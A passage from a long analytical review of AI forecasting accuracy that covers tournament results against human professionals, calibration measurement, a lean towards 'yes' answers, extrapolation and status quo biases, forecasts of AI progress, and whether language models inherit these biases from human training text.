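| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*The summer 2026 interval is an estimate from the published p-value.*

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so the professionals' lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. The interval is wide enough that either team could be several points better. The improvement since mid-2025 is much clearer, because the intervals for Q2 2025 and the two 2026 seasons don't overlap.

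In summer, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places in a combined ranking, down from nine in spring. Expanding the bot team to include all 274 summer bots didn't help. It scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots pulled the median away from the best forecasts.

The professionals and the bots also had different strengths in the spring, despite similar average scores. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, they often did so by a larger margin. The bots were slightly ahead on questions with numeric answers and slightly behind on the others, though there were too few questions of each kind to be confident in these differences.

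### Simple bots and specialised systems

A model with a news search and a single prompt used to be hard to beat. Metaculus's own best bot of this kind came 2nd out of 96 in Q2 2025, but 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Better models also mattered. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in the GPT-5 series.

The Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly, shows a similar gap. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 a single-prompt bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd, while a system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters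 on social and political questions.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. So far, the evidence of matching those forecasters is for the specialised systems. A probability from a chatbot without search may be less accurate than one from Cassi's system.

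### Forecasting with the market price in view

Matching superforecasters is weaker evidence of a model's skill if both started from the same good forecast. The superforecasters also had the market price that ForecastBench supplies with each market question. That price dates from ten days before forecasts are due. One superforecaster wrote that the market price of 36% seemed about right.

Dominus tested whether forecasters improved on the market. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few out of hundreds of entries will beat the market by luck.

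The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Taken alone, the superforecasters' lead over the market has a p-value of 0.017, and Cassi's has a p-value of 0.004. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it had scored well on the same leaderboard.

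The count of 442 makes the entries look worse than they were. Dominus describes the comparison as being with the market price in the prompt, but the adjusted scores use the price on the day forecasts were due. That later price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would also appear to do worse than the market. When Dominus compared the published scores with the score for copying the price in the prompt, 204 of 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) did no better than copying.

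It is unclear how many systems copy market prices. Good Judgment points to GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. In one anonymous entry among the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But good forecasters will often agree with a good market, and half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to disagree.

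A system that follows a well-calibrated market will be well calibrated without doing any forecasting of its own, and it will repeat the market's mistakes. Good Judgment gives an example from 2023. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures prices moved sharply towards implying that the US Federal Reserve had finished raising interest rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. A model that took its forecasts from those prices would have overreacted too, even if it had no tendency to overreact on its own.

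Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanation for one meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 meeting, putting the chance of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. That difference improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, and Good Judgment chose the example, so it is weak evidence of who forecasts these decisions better in general.

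### Calibration without search

Tournament scores combine calibration with other aspects of accuracy. Nel used KalshiBench, the test of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, to measure calibration separately for five models without search. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident and that long reasoning made calibration worse.

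Much of the gap for GPT-5.2 probably comes from how it reported probabilities. The prompt's instructions were to answer "yes" or "no" and then give the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, so it had probably stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If so, the scoring treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast that the event would happen.

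| Model | Published gap | "Yes" answers | Probabilities above 50% | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 | 74% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 | 74% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 72 | 180 | 82% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 69 | 299 | 80% | 65% |

*Calculated from Nel's results. Average confidence treats a forecast of 20% as 80% confidence in "no".*

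If the models did misread the question, the last two columns are a fairer measure of their calibration. In those columns, GPT-5.2 was about 15 percentage points too confident on average, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the published one. The claim that reasoning harms calibration also looks doubtful. When Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, all eight scored better at the higher setting, under a scoring rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence.

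Claude Opus 4.5 mostly used the scale as intended, so its results are the most informative. Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends. It gave 20 events a probability of at least 90%, averaging 95%, and 14 of them happened. It gave 36 events less than 10%, averaging 5%, and seven happened. Small samples exaggerate such gaps, though. With 300 questions spread evenly over ten probability bands, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average gap of about 6 percentage points, because the share of 30 events that happen rarely matches the stated probability exactly.

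Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used a much larger sample of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, about half of which resolved after June 2025. They gave six models only the question, without search or a market price. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. A small Qwen model did worse than the base rate, and a larger one roughly matched it. The newer Claude models were no better than the older ones, and all four tended to err on the same questions.

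Li and colleagues also divided the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty is the Brier score for always forecasting the base rate. An imaginary overconfident forecaster who gives 99% and 1% to events with true frequencies of 80% and 20% could have a calibration error of 0.04, a resolution of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.24. Adding the calibration error to the uncertainty and subtracting the resolution gives a Brier score of 0.20.

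On the later questions, Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect calibration would have improved its score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Its bigger weakness was low resolution, as would be expected of a model without access to news. But a calibration error of 0.012 still matters to someone using the probabilities. Because it is an average of squares, it corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between the forecast probability and how often the events happened.

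### Calibration of current systems

Those tests used models from 2024 to early 2026. For current models with search, the best figures are still the gaps Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If they used a few hundred questions, a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap about as large as GPT-6 Astra's 0.058.

Metaculus reports its spring results as scores against other forecasters and doesn't include a calibration curve for the bot team. The scores still put a limit on how badly calibrated the team can be. If two teams had the same information, and one gave 99% to events that happen 80% of the time while the other gave 80%, the overconfident team would lose by about 43 points per question on average. The bot team finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, so it can't have been that overconfident unless it had far better information than they did.

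A full system's calibration may also depend as much on a final statistical correction, like the one Alur and colleagues used, as on the underlying model.

### How a calibrated forecaster can still extrapolate

Opposite errors can cancel out across different kinds of events, as with the monthly figures in the earlier example. Suppose a system gives each of 200 events a 70% probability. For half of them, a recent trend points towards the event. For example, a party that has been gaining in the polls may win, or a price that has been rising may pass some level. The other half have no such trend.

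| Events | Forecast | Number that happen | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a recent trend | 70% | 60 | 10 points too high |
| 100 without one | 70% | 80 | 10 points too low |
| All 200 | 70% | 140 | None |

A calibration curve shows only the last row, so it doesn't reveal the bias. The bias also has little effect on accuracy. The system's average Brier score is 0.21. If it had given 60% to the events with a trend and 80% to the others, the score would have been 0.20, an improvement of about one point on the Brier Index. On the FutureEval scale, the system would lose about 2.4 points per question to an unbiased rival with the same information. The confidence intervals for both 2026 seasons include a deficit of that size, so the bot team could have a bias like this and still produce the published results.

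High accuracy rules out extreme bias. An error in the forecast probability adds its square to the Brier score, so misjudging every event by 30 percentage points would add 0.09, nine times as much as misjudging each by 10. A system with a bias that large on many questions would have difficulty matching the superforecasters. A moderate bias, or a large one that affects only a small share of questions, would be much harder to notice.

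Extrapolation sometimes affects the calibration curve. If a system gives a 70% probability only to events that a trend favours, and 60% of them happen, the curve will show overconfidence. But the curve would look the same if the system had relied too much on a single news report, so overconfidence isn't evidence of extrapolation.

Correcting forecasts to match the overall rate can even create the bias. If the system had first given 60% to all 200 events, it would have been right about those with a trend and 20 points too low on the rest. Since 70% of all the events happened, the correction would raise every forecast to 70%. The average forecast would then match the overall rate, but the forecasts for events with a trend would be 10 points too high.

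### Results split by recent trend

None of these benchmarks reports calibration separately for events with and without a recent trend. Nel divides results by subject, such as sports or politics. Li and colleagues also divide them by how much money people traded on a question and whether the event came before or after the model's training data ended. Metaculus compares yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions, and Dominus groups forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%. None of these divisions isolates the effect of trends, because each group probably contains questions about both kinds of event.

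A researcher could use ForecastBench to check calibration separately for series that had been rising and series that had been falling when the forecasts were due. Its dataset questions come from series whose past values are public, so the researcher could look up which way each one had been moving.

Measuring calibration takes many questions. If 100 independent events each had a 70% chance, 60 or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time, so 100 forecasts at a single probability level are just about enough to detect a 10-point error. FutureEval's spring season had fewer than 200 yes-or-no questions across all probability levels. ForecastBench has thousands, but many follow related series, such as share prices that rise and fall together, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

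Prompt instructions would matter too. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. If those bots did not extrapolate, the prompt might be the reason, and the same models could behave differently when a user simply asks what will happen next.

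## Whether model forecasts expect too much change or too little

The Brier score treats a forecast that is 20 points too high the same as one that is 20 points too low. To find out whether a forecaster expects too much to happen, a researcher can average the signed error instead:

signed error = forecast probability − outcome

As in the Brier score, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 30% chance and one happens, the average signed error is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, so the forecaster expected too many of them to happen.

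But a positive average doesn't show which outcome the forecaster thought too likely. Suppose a country's unemployment rate has risen from 4.0% to 4.6% in a few months, and newspapers report that a new jobs programme could bring it below 4.4% next month. One forecaster expects the rate to keep rising, another expects it to fall below 4.4%, and a third expects no change. Each puts too much probability on a different outcome.

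| Next month's rate | Expects the trend to continue | Expects the reported possibility | Expects no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.8% | Too high | Too low | Too low |
| 4.4% to 4.8% | Too low | Too low | Too high |
| Below 4.4% | Too low | Too high | Too low |

Following the trend and believing the reports both mean expecting too much change, but only following the trend is extrapolation bias.

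### A lean towards "yes"

Tournament questions usually ask whether something will happen, so a forecaster who believes reports of what might happen will lean towards "yes". Bots leaned this way in Metaculus's tournament in the third quarter of 2024. Events that the team of nine leading bots gave about a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. These were only a fifth of the questions, or a little over 20, so about three events happened when the forecasts implied six or seven. Chance could explain that gap, but the team's overall calibration curve also showed events happening less often than forecast. On the five questions where the bots lost most to the professionals, the bots had given a 70% to 75% chance to events that didn't happen.

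The bots' answers to related questions were also inconsistent. One set had three questions about the total value of all cryptocurrencies at the end of September: whether it would be above $1.5 trillion, above $2 trillion, or between the two. The last two probabilities should add up to the first. In sets like this, the professionals' sum was 2% too large on average, while the bots' was 24% too large.

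Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found the same lean in a larger sample. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 Metaculus questions without search, with average signed errors of +0.118, +0.071 and +0.140 respectively. With so many questions, any of these errors is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the questions dated from 2019, so the models may have remembered the answers, but this would bring the forecasts closer to the outcomes and make the lean look smaller.

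It's less clear that these models expected change. Most forecasting questions resolve "no", including 67% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. A forecaster that answers 50% whenever it has no idea will therefore expect too many events, even if it doesn't believe the world changes quickly. This could explain the results, since the 2024 bots stayed closer to 50% than the professionals did, and Spiro's models had no news to work with.

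Hedging of this kind can also explain the cryptocurrency sums. Suppose the right probabilities are 80% for the whole range and 40% for each of its two parts. A forecaster who moves every answer halfway to 50% will give 65% for the whole and 45% for each part. The parts then add up to 90%, which is 38% more than the forecast for the whole.

The top bot in the next tournament didn't have this problem. Its maker, Phil Godzin, told the models in the prompt that only 35% of Metaculus questions end in "yes" and that they had been overconfident in the past. Metaculus found the bot well calibrated, and its five worst losses to the professionals were all on events that happened after it had given them a chance of 23% or less. This fits the idea that the earlier bots had ignored how often questions end in "yes". But Godzin's bot also used more news sources than most and forecast related questions together,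 so what the prompt told the models may not be the reason.

It is unknown whether current systems still have this lean. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses, reports that a statistical correction improved the Brier scores of bots in two later tournaments by 0.016. The improvement shows that the bots' probabilities were still off, but it doesn't show in which direction. Wilson reports that the best bots had nearly caught up with the professionals by summer 2026, which leaves less room for a large error of any kind.

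Optimism can also look like a lean towards "yes". *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models and found that 14 gave too much probability to good outcomes, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards bad ones. An optimistic model will overestimate both the chance that two countries sign a ceasefire, which would be a change, and the chance that an existing ceasefire holds, which would not. Such a model would seem to expect too much change if many of the questions were about hoped-for events, and too little if many were about feared ones.

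### When news makes forecasts worse

If models give too much weight to what they have just read, adding news to the prompt should sometimes make their forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested this on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, split equally among six subjects. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with no outside information and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question opened.

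| Subject | Correct answers without news | Correct answers with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |

*Out of 100: four models answered 25 questions on each subject. Calculated from the results of Karkar and Chopra.*

The published Brier scores are less reliable than these counts. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. A forecaster with that accuracy can't score worse than 0.34 if it always assigns its own answer a probability above 50%. The scoring probably treated confidence in a "no" as the probability of "yes". The same error seems to have affected GPT-5.2's score in Nel's test.

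With news, the total number of correct answers fell only from 382 to 373 out of 600, and GPT-5 got five more right. The effect on each subject was measured with 25 questions, so it could easily differ in another sample. Wang and colleagues later found that search helped all eight newer models they tested. Those models could choose what to look up, while the models here received the results of a single search.

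Karkar and Chopra also read the models' explanations and identified recurring mistakes. Some had nothing to do with change. Asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, a model with news confused an academic programme with the Mid-America Trucking Show. They classified other mistakes as recency bias, meaning that recent news outweighed longer experience. Their main example is a question from 11 June 2025, which asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later:

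1. Without news, the model didn't know where the index stood, so it considered several possibilities. It put the chance of "yes" at about 10% if the index was at 5,800, 25% to 40% if it was between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50% to 65% if it was already at 6,000 or above.
2. It judged that the index was probably below 6,000 and answered 34%.
3. The news extracts then reported that the index had returned to 6,000 for the first time since February and that strategists had raised their targets for the end of the year.
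4. With the index near 6,000, the model reasoned that it needed to rise by only 0.8% in two days, which it considered about as likely as not. It also cited momentum and the optimistic mood.
5. It settled on 55%, took off a point because the index might fall back, and answered 54%. The index was not above 6,050 on 13 June, so the answer was "no".

Karkar and Chopra conclude that the headlines overwhelmed the model's earlier judgement. But 54% is within the range the model had already given for an index at 6,000 or above. Most of the increase came from learning a relevant fact, and a good forecaster would also have raised the probability.

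The larger mistake was overestimating how often the index rises by that much, which the model did with and without the news. If the index's daily movements have a standard deviation of about 1%, its two-day movements have one of about 1.4%, and the chance of a rise above 0.8% is about 28%. The model may have extrapolated the recent rise or overestimated how much share prices move in either direction. Asking for the chance of a 0.8% fall would distinguish these explanations. The model would give a low probability if it was extrapolating the rise, and about the same 54% if it was overestimating all movements.

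In another example, the question was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025, and they weren't. Karkar and Chopra say the model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" after reading speculation about higher tariffs. In the full explanation they print, the answer is "no" both times, and the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 42%. The news also included some reports that tariffs were already at 145%, so some increase in the probability was reasonable. Neither example clearly shows a model accepting whatever it read last.

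### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI itself, by contrast, have tended to expect too little change. Alexander reports that leading human forecasters and AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In early summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. AI agents had found the solution, and a computer had checked it.

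One event can't refute a 5% forecast, because one in twenty such events should happen. Many misses in the same direction are more persuasive. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) collected such misses from the previous 18 months.

| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
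| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

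According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Todd scored only forecasts by people, so the results don't show whether models make the same mistake. Alexander's report does cover AI systems, but its one figure doesn't separate their forecasts from the human ones. Other evidence suggests that models expect too much change. The three models that Spiro tested overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points on average, though on only 24 questions. In early 2025, bots gave an 81% chance that one of Metaculus's own bots would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest, while the professionals gave it 0.7%. One did, but the bots that made the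 forecast were simply optimistic about AI. Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* explains that they hadn't found out that the contestants were ranked 277th and 299th at the time.

As Todd explains them, his errors were the opposite of extrapolation bias. AI progress had accelerated in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He also hadn't appreciated that when progress is exponential, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In laboratory experiments, people also underestimate exponential growth. A model could make the same mistakes, or it could underestimate progress for a simpler reason, such as training data that end before the latest systems came out.

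Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a survey with scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

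The timing of Todd's article also makes underestimates easier to find. A forecast that a score will reach 32% by December can prove too low in September, but not too high until December. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows with simulations that this problem affects even a perfect forecaster. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year, and half of those that will happen do so by the end of June. A researcher who looks only at the settled questions in July will find about 15 events that happened and none that didn't, so 30% will look much too low.

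Todd wrote in October, before many of the deadlines had passed, and he says his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 might still prove too high. Timing can't explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath. But many of these misses depend on the speed of AI progress, so a single mistake about that trend could produce all of them. That makes them weak evidence that forecasters expect too little change in general.

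### Chinese unemployment and the Super Bowl

Two questions on which bots beat the professionals show how hard it is to give a forecast a label such as "trend following" or "status quo". Both come from Metaculus's published list of the bots' biggest wins and losses.

In 2024, bots and professional forecasters estimated the probability that China's youth unemployment rate for August would exceed 18.0%. The bots gave this a 62% chance and the professionals 6%, and the rate did exceed 18.0%. It had jumped in July. According to Metaculus, the bots expected the spike to continue, while the professionals relied on a past pattern of seasonal declines.

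The bots' 62% forecast is consistent with following a trend, expecting no change or saying "yes" too often. The official rate rose from 13.2% in June to 17.1% in July, so a bot working from those figures would have had to expect a further rise to give the correct answer, "yes". But the explanation that Metaculus quotes, from a bot using GPT-3.5, was that the rate would probably "remain above 18.0%". That bot seems to have predicted no change from a figure it had got wrong. The bots in that period also had a general lean towards "yes", which would have raised their forecast.

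The other question was whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. The professionals gave this a 78% chance and the bots 20%, and he didn't attend. According to Metaculus, the forecasts differed because the bots gave more weight to the status quo, while the professionals relied too much on his attendance in the previous two years and his association with Donald Trump.

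But the man had attended two years running, so going again would also have been the status quo. The bots' answer counts as "no change" only if the starting point is that no visit has been announced. One bot cited the lack of any public report of a plan to attend, as a forecaster who relies on reported possibilities would. That bot was one of Metaculus's own, whose standard prompt favours the status quo, so its forecast may reflect the prompt more than the model.

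### A sample that could show a bias

Even with clear labels, two cases couldn't establish a bias. About one in 17 of the events that perfectly calibrated professionals put at 6% will happen, and a list of the biggest gaps between bots and professionals selects for those events.

The same problem affects the five worst losses of Godzin's bot, which Metaculus picked after seeing the results. Metaculus calculates that if the bot's probabilities had been right, all five events would have happened less than once in a thousand times. That would be strong evidence against the bot's calibration if someone had chosen the five questions in advance. But if a calibrated bot gives 20% to each of 50 independent events, about ten should happen, and the same calculation for any five of those ten would also give a probability below one in a thousand.

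To measure these leanings, a researcher would need to choose the questions before anyone knew the outcomes and keep all of them, including the dull ones. Someone who hadn't seen the forecasts would record which way each quantity had been moving, what "no change" would mean, and whether news reports had raised the possibility of the event. The sample would need many questions where these three point to different answers, as in the unemployment example at the start, and a mix of good and bad events. The researcher would use a prompt that didn't recommend the status quo and score the forecasts only after every deadline had passed.

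The average signed error in each group would show the direction of the bias. If forecasts were too high when a trend favoured the event and too low when a trend opposed it, the model would be extrapolating too much. If forecasts were too low for all kinds of change, the model would be biased toward the status quo.

Such a test would need roughly 280 independent questions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them, if the forecaster's Brier score is about 0.18.

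The lean towards "yes" is easier to test because the researcher doesn't need to know the outcomes. A researcher can ask a model in one prompt whether unemployment will be above 4.8% next month and in another whether it will be 4.8% or lower. If the two probabilities add up to more than 100% across many such pairs, the model assigns too much probability to whatever possibility the question raises.

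## Whether training on human text transmits the bias

A model can make the same forecasting errors as people without having learned them from people. The case that it did learn them rests on four premises:

- Extrapolative judgments are common in the human text that models train on.
- A model picks up these judgments when it learns to predict the next piece of text.
- What it learned from commentary also shapes its forecasts when someone gives it a series of numbers.
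- Post-training doesn't remove the habit.

Gao and colleagues, who make this argument most fully, found that prompts failed to remove the bias and take this as a sign that it sits in the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's share rankings that training passed on the human tendency to expect recent performance to continue. Both papers demonstrate the bias in finished models, but neither compares models pretrained on different text, so the link to human writing is an inference.

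The failure of prompts to remove the bias is only weak evidence that the model learned it from human text. A model's parameters also store tendencies learned from human raters or from tables of accurate data, and a prompt could fail to remove those too. Further training can correct the bias, but that doesn't show where the bias came from, because training can correct errors of any origin.

### What the text contains and what a model learns from it

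The claim that human text contains extrapolation is the easiest to accept. In the surveys that Greenwood and Shleifer studied, investment newsletter writers expected higher returns after the market had risen, and models may train on such newsletters. But neither finance paper measured how common such judgments are or how often writers warn against them.

Human text also contains evidence against extrapolating from recent trends. Chen and colleagues mention two papers from 1990, by Jegadeesh and by Lehmann, which reported large profits from betting that recent share returns would reverse. Together the papers have more than 6,000 citations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have learned about reversals from this literature. The training text probably also includes research on extrapolation bias. So we can't predict from the text alone whether a model will follow trends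 or bet against them.

What a model learns also depends on the kind of document it is trained on. Suppose that 60% of articles written after a rise in a share price predict a further rise, but the price rises again only 50% of the time. A model trained to predict the text of the articles will learn the 60% rate, while one trained to predict the next figure in a table of prices will learn the 50% rate. Most language models train on both kinds of document, and a prompt with twelve returns and a request for a forecast partly resembles both.

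The best evidence that models absorb human prejudice from text concerns social stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several models at different points in training. They checked which sentence in a pair a model gave the higher probability, where the two sentences differed in one description, such as whether Italy is full of lazy or diligent people. In OLMo 2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of pretraining.

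The researchers also counted how often the words in each sentence appeared together in samples of the training text. The more common the stereotyped pairing was relative to the alternative, the more the model tended to favour it. This relationship was absent before training but consistently present from about step 2,000, while the model was still learning basic language skills.

A stereotype is a link between words, though, and next-word prediction teaches such links most directly. Overestimating persistence is a rule for turning one set of numbers into another, so the inheritance argument needs evidence that a model which learned to write "the rally will continue" also forecasts a higher number after a series of high numbers, which the finance papers assume.

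### Models that learn from numbers

Some forecasting models learn from series of numbers instead of text. If they also extrapolate too much, the bias can arise without human commentary. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested two such models, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5. They gave each model 200 values of an artificial series and had it forecast the next 200. They conclude that both models tend to overestimate persistence, possibly because their training data contain so many trends and regular cycles.

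Their measure doesn't show this, because they calculated persistence from the path of the forecasts, not from how the forecasts responded to the latest value. For AR(1) series with an average of 0, both models produced nearly flat lines close to 0 at every level of persistence except the highest, 0.98. A good forecaster would do much the same, since the effect of the latest value soon fades. But a nearly flat line that drifts slightly has a high measured persistence, because each point is close to the one before. Testing for human-like overreaction would require comparing the first forecast with the last value the model saw.

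The design of these models affects how much they rely on recent values. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares the original Chronos with Chronos-Bolt, a related model that represents numbers differently. Chronos tends to copy what followed an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the latest one, while Chronos-Bolt relies mainly on recent history.

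Language models have a similar copying mechanism. Parts of the model called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) argue in *Context parroting* that this explains why language models can forecast number series at all. A model could learn to copy from any repetitive text, including computer code and song lyrics, so it could acquire this skill without also acquiring human opinions about trends.

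### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran the most direct experiment on where human-like biases arise, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They wanted to separate the influence of pretraining from that of instruction data, the example requests and answers that developers use in post-training. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each pairing three times, changing only the random elements of training, which produced 12 models.

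They scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, for example, one version asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If mentioning 74% raises the answer, as it tends to with people, the score is positive. Scores range from −1 to 1.

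Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. When Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by pretraining, the average distance between models in different groups was 12% larger than within a group, compared with 4% when they grouped them by instruction data. Six models that other developers had built on Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by pretraining. But the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale where 1 means completely separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for instruction data and 0.01 for random groups.

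None of the 32 biases is extrapolation. The closest are conservatism (adjusting too little to new evidence), the availability heuristic (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) and status quo bias. In this test, status quo bias is a preference for keeping things as they are, not a forecast that they will stay that way.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
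|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Availability heuristic | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

*Average scores over three training runs, from Itzhak and colleagues.*

The main finding doesn't clearly hold for these three biases. Pretraining made more difference than instruction data for the availability heuristic, but less for conservatism. The status quo bias scores varied too much to interpret. The three runs of OLMo with Tulu-2 produced −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

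A more basic problem with using this experiment as evidence of inheritance is that it explains why models differ, but OLMo and T5 both learned from human text. If human text gave every model the same extrapolation bias, both would have it, and it would not appear as a difference between them. The two models also differ in size and architecture (the way their internal calculations are arranged), so a difference between them may have nothing to do with their training text. Itzhak and colleagues leave open which aspect of pretraining matters, and their candidates include how a model splits text into pieces.

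### Whether a habit survives post-training

A bias can be hard to attribute to one stage of training. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and the pretrained T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed the bias. After their developers' instruction training, T5 scored 0.50, while OLMo scored −0.32, the opposite of the human pattern. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, OLMo's average score stayed negative and T5's stayed positive.

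They interpret this as a hidden tendency that forms in pretraining and shows up only later. The swap supports this interpretation, because the direction of the bias followed the pretrained model. But post-training still produced the measurable bias, and OLMo's bias was one that people don't have. Finding extrapolation in a chatbot therefore doesn't show that its pretrained version extrapolates too.

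Social stereotypes seem more stable. Yahia and colleagues found that overall stereotype scores changed little during post-training, although some kinds of stereotype became slightly stronger or weaker. One likely reason is that developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, can move a model from its starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as redistributing probability among answers the pretrained model could already give.

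An extrapolation bias could survive post-training, but it wouldn't have to. If a pretrained model sometimes forecasts 6 and sometimes 2 when the right answer is 2, rewarding accuracy could make it forecast 2 much more often. Ordinary post-training includes few such rewards, because human raters seldom know how the forecasted events turned out.

### The order of the input

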